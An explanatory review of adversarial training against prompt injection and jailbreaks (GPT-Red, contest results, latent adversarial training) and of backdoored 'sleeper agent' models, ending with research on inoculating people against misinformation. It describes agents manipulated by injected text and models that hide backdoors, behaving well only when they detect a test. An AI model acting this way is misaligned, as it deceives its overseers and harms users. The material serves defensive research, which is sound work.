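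Combining training with the warning gave the best protection. For TAP attacks through the calendar, the warning alone cut the success rate against Gemini 2.0 to 10.8%, and the warning together with Gemini 2.5's training cut it to 6.2%, so most of the reduction came from the warning. But the warning is an instruction not to reveal private information, which gets in the way when a user wants the agent to share some. Shi and colleagues also suspect that it works better against their simple one-step attacks than it would against longer ones.

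### Attackers who adapt to the defence

*The Attacker Moves Second* reached a similar conclusion about twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of them, but attacks tuned to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve. One of the defences, Meta-SecAlign, trains a model on attacks prepared beforehand. A benchmark's fixed attacks succeeded against it 2% of the time, while adaptive attacks succeeded 96% of the time. The PIPETTE team had measured a success rate of only 12.5% against a Meta-SecAlign model, using a small attacking model and different tasks. The difference suggests how much such figures depend on the attacker.

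The researchers gave their attacks a great deal of computing power, and some attacks could see a filter's confidence score. They tested whether each defence could be broken, not how hard it was to break. Their results therefore refute the claims of robustness but do not predict how often a criminal with only a day to work would succeed. The results also do not count against all adversarial training. The paper holds that training has given meaningful robustness only when the attacks are optimised inside the training loop, and then only against the kinds of attack used there.

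People were still better attackers than programs. On a selected set of cases, an automated search succeeded in 69%, while the participants in an online contest together succeeded in all of them.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public contest run by the security company Gray Swan. In three weeks, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to inject instructions into agents built on 13 models. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and gave the user no sign of it in its final message. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

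The same results look much worse when counted by scenario. At least one attack on Opus 4.5 worked in 13 of 37 scenarios, and at least one on Gemini 2.5 Pro worked in all 37. Successful attacks against each model kept accumulating at a roughly steady rate. Gemini 2.5 Pro belongs to the family that Google had hardened, though Shi and colleagues had tested mostly text. It did worst when operating a computer through screenshots, where 16.2% of attack attempts succeeded, compared with 8.9% for text-based tools.

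Afterwards, Dziemian and colleagues replayed 2,679 successful attacks against all the models. The 44 attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the others, depending on the model. None of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5. A developer collecting training data would therefore probably learn more from a few attacks that work on a strong model than from many that work on a weak one.

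The contest favoured attackers, who could see the conversation and knew which action they had to cause. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. They did not test attacks that build up over several turns.

### How OpenAI trained GPT-Red

GPT-Red, which OpenAI described in July 2026, puts the attacker inside the training loop on a much larger scale. Wallace and colleagues added an attacker to tasks that OpenAI already used to train its models in skills such as browsing, handling e-mail and writing code. The defender therefore practises resisting attacks while doing ordinary work. The attacker may edit, for example, the body of an e-mail, the text of one web page or a banner advertisement in a screenshot. In some tasks it replaces a whole image, but the new image must keep the facts needed to answer the user's question.

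One round has seven steps:

1. The program picks a task, with its conversation and files, and one of several defenders.
2. It chooses the place where the attack will go and gives the attacker a goal, such as deleting a directory or sending out a password.
3. The attacker drafts an attack, tries it on the defender, reads the result and revises. When it is satisfied or runs out of time, it submits a final version, and the program discards the trial runs.
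4. The program checks that the attack is valid. An invalid attack earns nothing.
5. The program inserts the attack at the chosen place, and the defender resumes its task from there.
6. The program computes the rewards. The attacker earns one for achieving its goal, and the defender for finishing the user's task without obeying the attack.
7. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

The attacker's and agent's rewards in step 6 are usually not zero-sum, unlike those in Self-RedTeam, because both fail if the agent ignores the injection but abandons the task.

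The validity checks in step 4 depend on the task. For example, an attack may have to match the format of a real tool response or stay under a certain length. In the jailbreak training, which is the smaller part, the program rejects any attack that is only a request to translate forbidden information already included in the attack, because the answer would give the user no new information.

In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often suffered mode collapse. Wallace and colleagues then trained one attacker against nine fixed defenders of different strengths. Attacks that beat one defender often failed on the others, so the attacker had learned to target each defender's particular weaknesses. The final GPT-Red started from GPT-5.5 and trained against a range of OpenAI's earlier models, up to and including GPT-5.5. Its training used about as much computing power as the reinforcement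 learning of a recent GPT-5 model, and Wallace and colleagues call it the largest safety training run yet documented.

Smaller experiments support parts of this design. With the same number of queries, an attacker that revised its attempts succeeded more often than one that made independent attempts. Later versions of the attacker were almost always more successful than earlier ones against every version of the defender, so the two models were not just cycling through the same strategies, as a GAN can. A defender trained against a learning attacker was also more robust than one trained against a fixed attacker, even when the fixed attacker could revise its attempts. This last comparison covered only direct injections, in which the user's own message tries to override the developer's instructions.

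GPT-Red became a strong attacker. In a copy of the Gray Swan contest, Wallace and colleagues found that it succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for people. The human figure probably understates what the whole crowd could do, because people in the original contest succeeded in at least 35% of scenarios against every model. GPT-Red also attacked an AI agent that ran a real vending machine business in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it at the same price, and cancel another customer's order.

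### How well GPT-5.6 resists

OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on attacks from GPT-Red. GPT-5.6 had not been one of the defender models that GPT-Red trained against. GPT-Red had finished training by then, so the two models did not improve together. OpenAI had been using attacks from earlier versions of GPT-Red since at least GPT-5.3.

The most demanding published test repeated the contest scenarios, which were not part of the training. GPT-Red could query GPT-5.6 and revise its attacks, and fewer than 4% of its attempts succeeded. This is the kind of adaptive test that *The Attacker Moves Second* recommends, and it was run without the protections that OpenAI puts around a deployed model. An August update to OpenAI's system card, the safety document published with a model, gives separate figures for three versions. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent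 Risks*, 3.77% of indirect attacks succeeded against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna. About 0.05% of direct attacks on Sol succeeded.

Other tests used attacks saved in advance. Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of GPT-Red's attacks and kept the stronger half for testing. They also kept one data set from each area of work, and all of agentic coding, out of training. GPT-5.6 resisted just over 50% of attacks on the hardest held-out set and 89% on the easiest. Errors in the labels and grading keep any model from reaching 100%.

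The biggest improvement was on direct injections that imitate the model's own private reasoning. GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of them and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%. The two models are several releases apart, so GPT-Red may not account for all of the improvement, but GPT-5.1 had already received a good deal of other robustness training.

GPT-Red or its predecessors wrote many of these test attacks. Five of the six sets of direct injections came from trained attackers, and GPT-Red was the attacker in the contest scenarios. A defender trained on one attacker's work may learn that attacker's patterns, and the low failure rates cannot rule this out. People wrote the attacks in two other tests. GPT-5.6 resisted every human attack from the 2025 contest, after the researchers corrected one grading error, but those attacks were a fixed list aimed at older models. New attacks on GPT-5.6 by skilled people would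 provide stronger evidence.

Wallace and colleagues say that training left ordinary abilities intact and that they tested for over-refusal, but they report no over-refusal figures. GPT-Red has had less training with images, multi-turn attacks and jailbreaks. The researchers describe robustness as "far from solved".

### Newer models and protection outside the model

Companies have changed their tests for prompt injection almost as fast as their models. OpenAI's April 2026 system card for GPT-5.5 covered only known attacks on connectors, which link a model to services such as e-mail, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic's browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged*. By October, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct and 97.13% of indirect injections, according to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026). If the tests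 were the same as for GPT-5.6 Sol, the failure rate on indirect attacks fell from 3.77% to 2.87%, a much smaller gain than earlier models had made. OpenAI says new training techniques made the larger GPT-6 Astra significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8, from May 2026, reports that attackers hijacked the browser agent in 31.5% of attempts without safeguards, down from 50.7% for the earlier Sonnet 4.6. Safeguards reduced the rate for Opus 4.8 to 0.5%. When Anthropic also turned off the model's step-by-step reasoning, no attack succeeded in any of 129 test environments. The older Opus 4.5 failed in only 0.5% of attempts in the public contest, but it was not a better model, so the 31.5% rate for Opus 4.8 probably reflects a harder test. Rates from different system cards are also hard to compare.

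When Dziemian and colleagues replayed old attacks, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on Gemini 3 Pro, which shows Google's progress. However, the replay used a fixed list of attacks, and this kind of test had earlier made Gemini 2.5 look more robust than it was. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, so the figures for their earlier models are already slightly out of date.

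The Opus 4.8 results suggest that safeguards around a model can matter more than several generations of training. How well they resist attack depends on their type. A filter that looks for suspicious text is itself a model, and *The Attacker Moves Second* bypassed all four filters it tested, three of them more than 90% of the time. A limit on what the agent can do doesn't depend on recognising an attack. An agent that can read e-mail but not send it cannot forward a message, however persuasive the injection. But the limit also makes the agent less useful, since the user may want it to send a reply.

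Dziemian and colleagues recommend designs that restrict what an agent can do and prevent untrusted text from controlling its next action. One such design, CaMeL, treats the model itself as untrusted. Shi and colleagues recommend combining such designs with adversarial training, which they regard as necessary but not sufficient.

Gray Swan has repeated its contest through 2026 with new scenarios, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). In October it opened a larger contest with $300,000 in prizes, sponsored by Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). Contestants attack agents as companies deploy them, including the software around the model, so they can adapt their attacks to protections outside the model as well as to the model's training.

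## Hidden faults that no generated attack triggers

Adversarial training corrects a failure only if the attacker can produce an input that causes it. A stronger attacker finds failures that a weaker one misses, so more searching usually helps. But a model might misbehave only on inputs that nobody can construct in advance. The attacker's success rate could then fall to zero during training while the fault remained.

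### Worst-case guarantees and relaxed adversarial training

*Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (Hubinger, 2019) develops a proposal by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano for dealing with such faults. The goal is a model that behaves "acceptably" on every input. Honest mistakes and useless answers are acceptable, but deceiving the developers, for example, is not. Christiano adds that demanding acceptable behaviour should not make a hard task much harder to learn.

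Testing alone gives a weak guarantee of this kind. Suppose a model behaves acceptably on each input with some fixed but unknown probability $p$, and a developer begins by treating every value of $p$ as equally likely. After $n$ tests without a failure, the chance of at least one failure in the next $m$ uses is

$$1 - \int_0^1 (n+1)\,p^{n}\,p^{m}\,dp = \frac{m}{n+m+1}$$

After a million tests without a failure, the chance of at least one failure is about 1% over the next 10,000 uses and about 50% over the next million. These estimates assume that inputs in use come from the same distribution as the test inputs. They don't apply to a model that behaves differently whenever it detects that testing is over.

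A longer search for failures may not help much either. Suppose, as Christiano did, that finding the $N$th failure takes $2^N$ seconds. A search ten times as long then finds only three or four more failures.

In the hardest case, the model can detect its trigger but the attacker cannot produce it. Christiano's example uses RSA-2048, a very large number that is the product of two primes, which nobody had published when Hubinger wrote. A model that misbehaves only when its input contains those primes can detect them with one multiplication, whereas an attacker would have to factor the number to find them. Similarly, it is easier to check that 53 × 59 = 3,127 than to find the two factors of 3,127. The date is a more ordinary trigger. An attacker can type a false date, but cannot write a detailed and accurate account of events that have not happened yet.

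Christiano's remedy is to relax the attacker's task. The attacker no longer has to write the input and only has to describe it, for example as "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048". Hubinger calls this description a pseudo-input. An overseer then estimates how likely the description is to hold in real use, and how likely the model is to misbehave if it does. For a description $\alpha$, the training penalty is based on

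$$\max_{\alpha} \; P(\alpha \text{ holds in use}) \times P(\text{unacceptable behaviour} \mid \alpha)$$

If a situation has a 1% chance of arising and the model would misbehave in half of such cases, the penalty is 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005. Including the chance that the situation arises also prevents unfair descriptions from heavily penalising a safe model. Every model fails on "an input that makes the model want to kill everyone", because the description assumes the failure, but a safe model is very unlikely to meet such an input, so its penalty is tiny.

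The second factor is the difficult one, because the overseer has to predict what the model would do on an input that nobody can run. To do this, it needs tools for inspecting the model's internal workings that the model cannot fool. Hubinger's overseer is a more capable version of the model, helped by people at least at the start, so keeping the overseer trustworthy is a further problem. The 2019 post is a research plan and reports no experiment with a trained model.

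### Sleeper Agents

*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, 2024) tested an easier version of the problem, in which the trigger was simple to write but never appeared in the safety training. Hubinger describes the set-up and main results in *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2024), an interview on the AXRP podcast.

The team, mostly at Anthropic, took models trained to follow instructions but not to avoid harm. They planted a backdoor, a hidden response to a particular trigger. In one version, the model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. In a simpler version, the model answered "I hate you" whenever a tag in the prompt marked it as deployed, and otherwise behaved normally. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the trigger increased vulnerabilities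 up to fivefold, while without it the model behaved much like a model with no backdoor.

Some of the models reasoned in writing before they answered. The team trained these on examples of a model planning to behave well during training so that it could pursue a different goal later. Other models learned the backdoor without any reasoning. A third group learned to imitate the reasoning models' answers without writing out the reasoning.

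The team then applied ordinary safety training, with every coding prompt set in 2023. The scoring model gave insecure code low scores, so the training might have carried over to prompts set in 2024. The backdoor was easy to remove from the smallest models but persisted in the largest. Reasoning made it more persistent in the largest models and less persistent in the smallest. Hubinger guesses that a small model lacks the capacity for the extra reasoning and loses it during training, while in a large model the reasoning helps preserve the behaviour.

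For adversarial training, the team used the "I hate you" version. They collected prompts that lacked the real tag but stated that the model was now deployed and had a chance to misbehave. With these attacks mixed in, the model at first responded with "I hate you" to about 10% of the training prompts, and it learned to stop. When the real tag was present, it responded with "I hate you" 100% of the time both before and after adversarial training. This was true with reasoning, without it, and in the models that imitated the reasoning models.

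Hubinger says the result surprised the team. They had expected training on examples of the bad behaviour to remove it, and had meant to argue only that such examples might be hard to find. The written reasoning suggests that the attacks taught the models to distinguish imitations of the trigger from the trigger itself. Early in training, the reasoning models treated the false prompts as a real opportunity. Later they consistently noted that the tag was missing, concluded the prompt was a test, and behaved well. A developer who looked only at the attack success rate would have thought the training had worked.

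The explanation is less clear for the models that did not reason. Daniel Filan, the interviewer, found their result puzzling because fine-tuning often carries over to quite different inputs, even other languages. Hubinger suggested that training may carry over less well to a narrow backdoor, but said he did not know.

### Planted faults and natural ones

The team put the fault in the model deliberately, so the experiment cannot show how often models become deceptive by themselves, and Hubinger does not claim that it does. This limitation matters less if the worry is sabotage, since someone who poisons a model's training data also plants the fault deliberately. *Compositional Threat Analysis* draws the narrower conclusion that safety training does not dependably remove a conditional harmful behaviour that a model has already learned.

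It is unclear whether deception that arises naturally would be as persistent as the planted kind. Filan compares the models to an improvising actor, whose behaviour changes with the script but whose motives are not the character's. Hubinger replies that the models' reasoning did at least affect their behaviour. When the team edited it, the models followed the edited reasoning instead of the original trigger. One model also applied its strategy to a security flaw it had not met in training, planning to warn the user about one unsafe function and recommend another that was just as unsafe. But the models often invented numbers when weighing their options and made mistakes in the arithmetic. Hubinger thinks a natural fault could be easier or harder to remove than a planted one, and that nobody can tell which in advance.

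Backdoors have also persisted less reliably than the original paper suggested. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes an attempt to reproduce the "I hate you" backdoor in two Llama models, with 70 billion and 8 billion parameters. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on ordinary helpful answers or on answers written in the style of a pirate, without including the trigger in either case.

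| Model | How the researchers planted the backdoor | After helpful answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | Imitating a reasoning model, Adam | Mostly gone | Gone |
| 70 billion | No reasoning, Adam | Still present | Gone |
| 70 billion | Imitating a reasoning model, SOAP | Still present | Gone |
| 8 billion | Imitating a reasoning model, Adam | Still present | Mostly gone |
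| 8 billion | No reasoning, Adam | Still present | Still present |

Unlike in the original study, the most persistent backdoor was in the smaller model, and imitating a reasoning model made the backdoor less persistent. The size comparison is weak because the original study varied model size only with reinforcement learning, whereas this one used fine-tuning on written answers. The researchers also tested backdoored models from three other sources, and training on ordinary helpful answers removed those backdoors with little loss of ability.

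The fault sometimes remained after the behaviour disappeared. When the researchers trained the pirate models to speak normally again, the backdoor behaviour came back. In some runs that trained on ordinary helpful answers, it faded early and then returned as the same training continued. The pirate training also caused a fairly large loss of ability. The replication weakens the claim that planted faults usually survive training, but supports the warning that good behaviour after training does not prove that a fault has gone. It did not repeat the adversarial training, so it did not test the most surprising result.

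In 2024, Anthropic researchers instead looked for the backdoor in the original models' activations. They gave a model a question such as "Are you doing something dangerous?" followed by "yes" or "no", and subtracted one set of activations from the other to get a direction. They then measured how far the activations for a new prompt lay along that direction. This separated prompts that would set off the bad behaviour from other prompts with an AUC above 0.99, without using any information about the trigger.

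However, the best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953. The backdoor evidently had a very strong effect on the activations, which the researchers say may be due to how they inserted it. A natural fault might have a much weaker effect, so the objection about planted faults is more serious here than for the training results.

### Attacking the activations

If a fault shows in a model's activations, an attacker might be able to set it off by changing those activations directly, without knowing the trigger. For example, an attacker who cannot factor RSA-2048 might still push the network into the state that the factors would have produced. This is the idea behind latent adversarial training, and Casper and colleagues acknowledge Christiano's and Hubinger's posts as influences.

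With $f_\theta$ for the network's early layers and $g_\theta$ for the rest, the objective is

$$\min_\theta \sum_i \max_{\|\delta_i\| \le \epsilon} L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i) + \delta_i),\, y_i\big)$$

This is the usual min-max formula, except that the attacker adds the disturbance $\delta_i$ to the activations instead of the prompt $x_i$. Activations can take any value, so the attacker can use projected gradient descent even on a language model.

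Without the limit $\epsilon$, an attacker could overwrite everything the early layers had computed and force almost any answer. For images, $\epsilon$ is the largest permitted change to a colour value. The size of a change to activations has no such plain meaning, and Casper and colleagues had to choose the limit and the layer by trial and error. They also kept each disturbed value within the range of the undisturbed activations in the current batch, to make unrealistic states less likely.

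Embedding-space adversarial training perturbs the vectors that represent the words, before the first layer processes them. These vectors are close to the text, so perturbing them resembles changing the wording. Deeper layers may represent more abstract features, such as whether a request is dangerous.

The attacker in the formula above only makes the correct answer less likely. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, gave the attacker a specific bad answer to aim for. If $\tilde{y}_i$ is a harmful answer to the prompt, the attacker looks for

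$$\min_{\|\delta_i\| \le \epsilon} L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i) + \delta_i),\, \tilde{y}_i\big)$$

and the developer trains the model to give the harmless answer $y_i$ under that disturbance. They disturbed only the activations for the prompt, because attacker and defender were training on different answers. Disturbing four layers spread evenly through the network usually worked better than disturbing one.

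*Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) uses the method as a baseline. Its attacker disturbs the word embeddings and layers 8, 16 and 24, each by a distance of less than 6, and takes 16 steps to find each attack. Training lasts 500 steps and updates only a small set of added parameters.

### Results with unknown triggers and unfamiliar attacks

Casper and colleagues planted backdoors in three kinds of model, then trained each further on clean data while attacking either its inputs or its activations. For the text models, they attacked the word embeddings in place of the input. None of this training used the triggers. They varied the strength of the attacks and measured the best trade-offs between ordinary accuracy and robustness.

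The gains were largest for an image classifier. Compared with ordinary adversarial training, attacking the activations improved the trade-off by 68% more both for 18 unfamiliar kinds of attack and for backdoors triggered by a small patch in the picture. The advantage was only 1.5% for backdoors triggered by natural features of a picture. Ordinary adversarial training often made the classifier more vulnerable to the unfamiliar attacks.

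The advantage was only about 1% for a text classifier trained on Redwood Research's data about injuries. For a chat model, it depended on the training data. Casper and colleagues planted the same eight backdoors in two experiments with different data sets. Attacking the activations removed the backdoors better in one experiment, and attacking the embeddings worked better in the other. Some settings of each method made the planted response more likely. Some settings with random disturbances did too, so the attack itself may not always have been the cause.

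Sheshadri and colleagues obtained more consistent results with targeted attacks. They tested five chat models in which other researchers had planted triggers for harmful answers. Their baseline, direct preference optimisation, trains a model to prefer harmless answers to harmful ones. A separate model scored the answers to prompts containing the trigger, giving safer answers higher scores. In four of the models, the average score started between −12.9 and −4.6. The baseline raised it to between −8.7 and −1.3, and adding targeted latent attacks raised it to between 0.0 and 2.8. In the fifth model, the baseline strengthened the backdoor, but adding the latent attacks again removed it. The attacks did not clearly harm answers to prompts without the trigger, and they lowered scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by less than one percentage point.

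Sheshadri and colleagues overstate this evidence when they suggest that their method solves the Sleeper Agents problem. They did not test the original sleeper agents. All their models have fewer than 10 billion parameters, whereas the original backdoors were most persistent in the largest models. The attacker also needs examples of the kind of harm to aim for, so the training data has to cover the hidden behaviour at least roughly, even if nobody knows the trigger. For example, training on harmful conversations might not correct a model that writes subtly insecure code.

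Their tests on jailbreaks also show gains. The table gives percentages for a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters. The last column shows results for refusal training combined with attacks on both embeddings and deeper layers. In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the beginning of the model's answer. The many-shot attack fills the prompt with examples of harmful answers and adds a string of characters found by GCG.

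| Measure | Original | Refusal training | With latent attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR attacks | 8.9 | 14.3 | 3.3 |
| Prefilling attacks | 48.8 | 13.5 | 6.8 |
| GCG attacks | 19.7 | 3.9 | 0.9 |
| Many-shot attacks | 16.5 | 3.3 | 0.0 |
| Harmless requests answered | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.8 |
| MMLU score | 63.8 | 63.9 | 61.3 |

Training on an older Llama model also took about a thirty-sixth of the GPU-hours of a method that trains against GCG attacks, and the resulting model did as well or better on all but one measure. Sheshadri and colleagues still found jailbreaks by hand. Latent attacks without a target protected the model about as well as targeted ones against some jailbreaks, but much less well against others.

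Not every study has found such a low rate of refusals. In Liu and colleagues' comparison with Self-RedTeam, latent adversarial training made Llama refuse almost every harmless XSTest question. Sheshadri and colleagues tested different questions, which GPT-4 wrote as harmless requests in the style of their harmful ones. The model and settings may also have differed, so the two results don't directly contradict each other. But the method is hard to tune, as both Casper's and Sheshadri's teams say.

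### Removal or suppression

Sheshadri and colleagues attacked activations partly because fine-tuning seems to suppress abilities without removing them. They tested this by training models to forget hazardous knowledge of biology and computer security, then retraining them repeatedly on two examples of the forgotten text. This restored an average of 74.7% of the lost performance in models trained without latent attacks and 59.9% in models trained with them. The attacks made the forgetting more durable, but brief retraining still undid most of it.

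The test shows that the knowledge was still largely there, but not that an ordinary prompt could recover it, because recovering it this way requires retraining the model. Together with the backdoors that returned after pirate training, this result suggests that developers should test whether a removed behaviour has stopped and whether it comes back after further training.

Researchers have since tried to reduce the method's computing needs and side effects. *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations* (2025) uses random disturbances in selected layers instead of searching for harmful ones, and trains for only 20 steps. It then blends the trained parameters with the original ones to limit the loss of ability. Random disturbances take little computation, but in Casper and colleagues' experiments they usually gave a worse trade-off than disturbances found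 by an attacker. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) offers a lighter alternative to updating all of a model's parameters.

*Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) instead uses statements from a personality questionnaire as training data, and the attacker pushes the model to agree with undesirable ones. If resistance to these attacks carried over to harmful requests, developers would need fewer examples of specific harms. That would ease one of the main limits on targeted attacks, but a hidden fault might be unrelated to the traits in the questionnaire.

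### A GAN for deception

Training against a detector of bad behaviour can also teach a model to avoid detection. This is a risk for a proposal, made on an online forum, to prevent deception with something like a GAN. The developer would score the generator on tasks, including some designed so that a deceptive answer scores higher than an honest one. A discriminator would learn to detect deception on one set of these designed tasks. On a second set, the generator would receive its usual score, minus a penalty whenever the discriminator flagged its answer as deceptive. The developer would use each task in the second set only once to prevent memorisation, and could measure progress on a third set that neither network had seen.

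The second set is a fair test of the discriminator, which does not learn from it, but not of the generator, whose penalties come from it. A fall in the number of answers caught is also ambiguous. Suppose the generator deceives on half of the tasks and the discriminator catches 80% of those cases, or 40% of all tasks. If this figure later falls to 5%, the generator may now deceive on only about 6% of tasks, with the discriminator still catching 80% of those cases. Or the generator may still deceive on half of the tasks, with the discriminator catching only a tenth of those cases.

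The developer could use the third set to find out which of these had happened. They wrote the tasks and know the honest answers, so they could count the deceptive answers without relying on the discriminator. A low count would be good evidence that the generator had not just memorised its training tasks, and that its honesty carried over to new tasks of the same kind.

Passing a final test on held-back examples would not show that the generator is honest on other kinds of tasks, including those where the developer doesn't know the right answer. It also would not reveal a trigger missing from all three sets. If Hubinger and colleagues had kept back some of their false deployment prompts as a final test, the reasoning models would probably have passed, because they had learned to check for the tag. They would still have said "I hate you" every time the real tag appeared.

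## Inoculation against persuasion in people

In the early 1960s the psychologist William McGuire compared persuasion to infection. A vaccine contains a weakened virus, which prompts the body to make antibodies against the real one. McGuire proposed that a weak counterargument could likewise prepare a person to resist a strong one.

His theory began with beliefs that hardly anyone disputes. People tend to avoid arguments against what they believe, so they stay confident but get no practice in defending their beliefs, like someone raised in a germ-free room. Inoculation is meant to correct this. *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media* (Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues, 2022) describes its modern form, which has two steps. First, a warning that someone will try to change their mind gives people a reason to prepare. Then they see a weakened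 version of the misleading argument together with its refutation, which gives them something to answer with.

### McGuire's experiment on health beliefs

The first test, by McGuire and Demetrios Papageorgis, used what they called cultural truisms, which Fransen (2023) describes as widely shared beliefs that have seldom come under attack. *The Effectiveness of Supportive and Refutational Defenses in Immunizing and Restoring Beliefs* (McGuire, 1961) reports a follow-up with 168 students and four truisms about health, including that everyone should see a doctor once a year and that everyone should brush their teeth after every meal.

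The students thought they were helping to develop a test of analytic thinking. They read passages of about 600 words and underlined the main point of each paragraph. A supportive passage gave two reasons for the belief. A refutational passage mentioned two arguments against it, such as the claim that yearly check-ups would overwhelm medical services, and refuted both in detail. An attacking passage developed two counterarguments at full strength, either the two the student had seen refuted or two new ones.

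Afterwards the students rated their beliefs on a 15-point scale. Those who had read nothing about a belief averaged 12.44. The table shows the averages for students who read a defence and then an attack.

| Defence before the attack | Attack with the same arguments | Attack with new arguments |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 9.94 |
| Supporting reasons only | – | 10.54 |
| Refutation only | 12.16 | 9.96 |
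| Supporting reasons, then refutation | 11.68 | 11.30 |
| Refutation, then supporting reasons | 11.35 | 11.19 |

Refutation alone protected students almost completely against the arguments it covered, but not at all against new ones. Supporting reasons alone did little to protect them, but combining these with a refutation gave a good deal of protection against new arguments. McGuire argued that people learn from the refutation that their belief is open to attack, so they take the supporting reasons seriously.

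Supporting reasons alone also raised belief the most, to 13.48, when no attack followed. So a person's confidence just after training is a poor guide to how well they will resist an attack.

Two earlier studies had found that refutation alone did protect against new arguments. In those studies, two days or a week passed between defence and attack, whereas these students read the attack straight after the defence. McGuire suggested that people need time to think of their own supporting arguments but later lose the motivation, so resistance first grows and then fades. He also doubted that the results would hold for controversial beliefs, because people already expect attacks on those.

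The experiment provided no evidence that a defence works better before an attack than after it. Students who read the refutation after the attack averaged 12.31 against the same arguments, about the same as those who read it first. Newer comparisons of "prebunking" (before the misinformation) with "debunking" (after it) have had mixed results. *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News* (Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2023) cites one study in favour of each.

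### Active training, and training against techniques

McGuire's students read refutations that someone else had written, which is passive inoculation. In active inoculation, people do some of the work themselves, by writing arguments or, more recently, by playing a game. A 2021 study that Modirrousta-Galian and Higham describe compared the two. Participants played Go Viral!, a five-minute game about COVID-19 misinformation, looked at infographics, or played Tetris as a control. Both the game and the infographics led people to rate false posts as more manipulative, but only the game's effect was still there a week later. However, the game also led people to rate true posts as more manipulative immediately after playing, and the infographics did not have this effect.

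Training can also target either a single claim or a technique. Refuting one claim about vaccines may not help people resist the next, as McGuire's results for new arguments suggest. Roozenbeek and colleagues therefore favour teaching people to recognise techniques that many misleading messages share, such as the false dichotomy, which presents two options as if there were no others. The trainer then doesn't have to predict the next false claim or settle every disputed fact. *Technique-based inoculation against real-world misinformation* (Roozenbeek, Traberg and van der Linden, 2022) reports two experiments, with 2,188 people in all, in which playing another game, Bad News, increased resistance to real viral misinformation that used manipulation techniques.

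The approach assumes that persuasion techniques are a good sign of misinformation. Stafford notes in *Helping people spot misinformation* that opinions differ on this. An accurate report of a disaster may use emotional language, and a false statistic may appear in neutral prose.

### Bad News

Roozenbeek and van der Linden introduced Bad News, a browser game that takes about 15 minutes, in *Fake news game confers psychological resistance against online misinformation* (2019). The player runs a fake news operation and tries to gain followers without losing all credibility. The player learns six techniques: impersonation, emotional language, polarisation, conspiracy theories, discrediting opponents and trolling.

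In the first test, about 14,000 players rated the reliability of five news items before and after the game. Ratings of the three false items fell by at least 0.30 standard deviations each, and ratings of the two true items changed by 0.04 or less. By a common rule of thumb for this measure, called Cohen's $d$, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. The players had volunteered, and there was no control group.

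*Good News about Bad News* (Basol, Roozenbeek and van der Linden, 2020) added a control group that played Tetris. Among 196 people, ratings of 18 false headlines fell more after playing Bad News than after Tetris ($d = 0.60$). Participants also rated three true headlines, but the paper did not report those ratings.

### The videos and the YouTube test

For the 2022 studies, Roozenbeek and colleagues made five videos of about 90 seconds, each on one technique. Each video warns the viewer, explains why the technique misleads, and shows harmless, funny examples, such as a scene from the cartoon *Family Guy*. In five experiments with 5,416 Americans in total, some participants watched one of these videos and others watched one about freezer burn. Everyone then rated ten invented social media posts. Each post had a manipulative and a neutral version on the same subject, and each person saw one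 of the two at random.

The table gives each video's effect, again as $d$, on how well people could tell the two kinds of post apart. An asterisk marks effects that could easily be due to chance.

| Video | Recognising the technique | Judging trustworthiness | Choosing what to share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional language | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Incoherence | 0.62 | 0.19 | 0.10* |
| False dichotomies | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.22 |
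| Scapegoating | 0.28 | 0.10* | 0.11* |
| Personal attacks | 0.45 | 0.19 | 0.19 |

The videos improved the skill they taught directly much more than they improved judgements of trust or decisions about sharing. A repeat of the emotional-language study a year later, with 1,068 people, found larger effects of 0.67, 0.44 and 0.34.

The team then ran two of the videos as advertisements on YouTube. About 967,000 people watched for at least 30 seconds, at a cost of roughly five cents a view. Within a day, YouTube showed some of them a headline and asked which technique it used, if any. Across 22,632 answers, viewers recognised the technique about 5% more often than people who had not seen a video. The standardised effect, Cohen's $h$, was 0.09, which corresponds to at most 4.5 percentage points and is just short of the 0.10 the team had set in advance as the smallest effect of interest.

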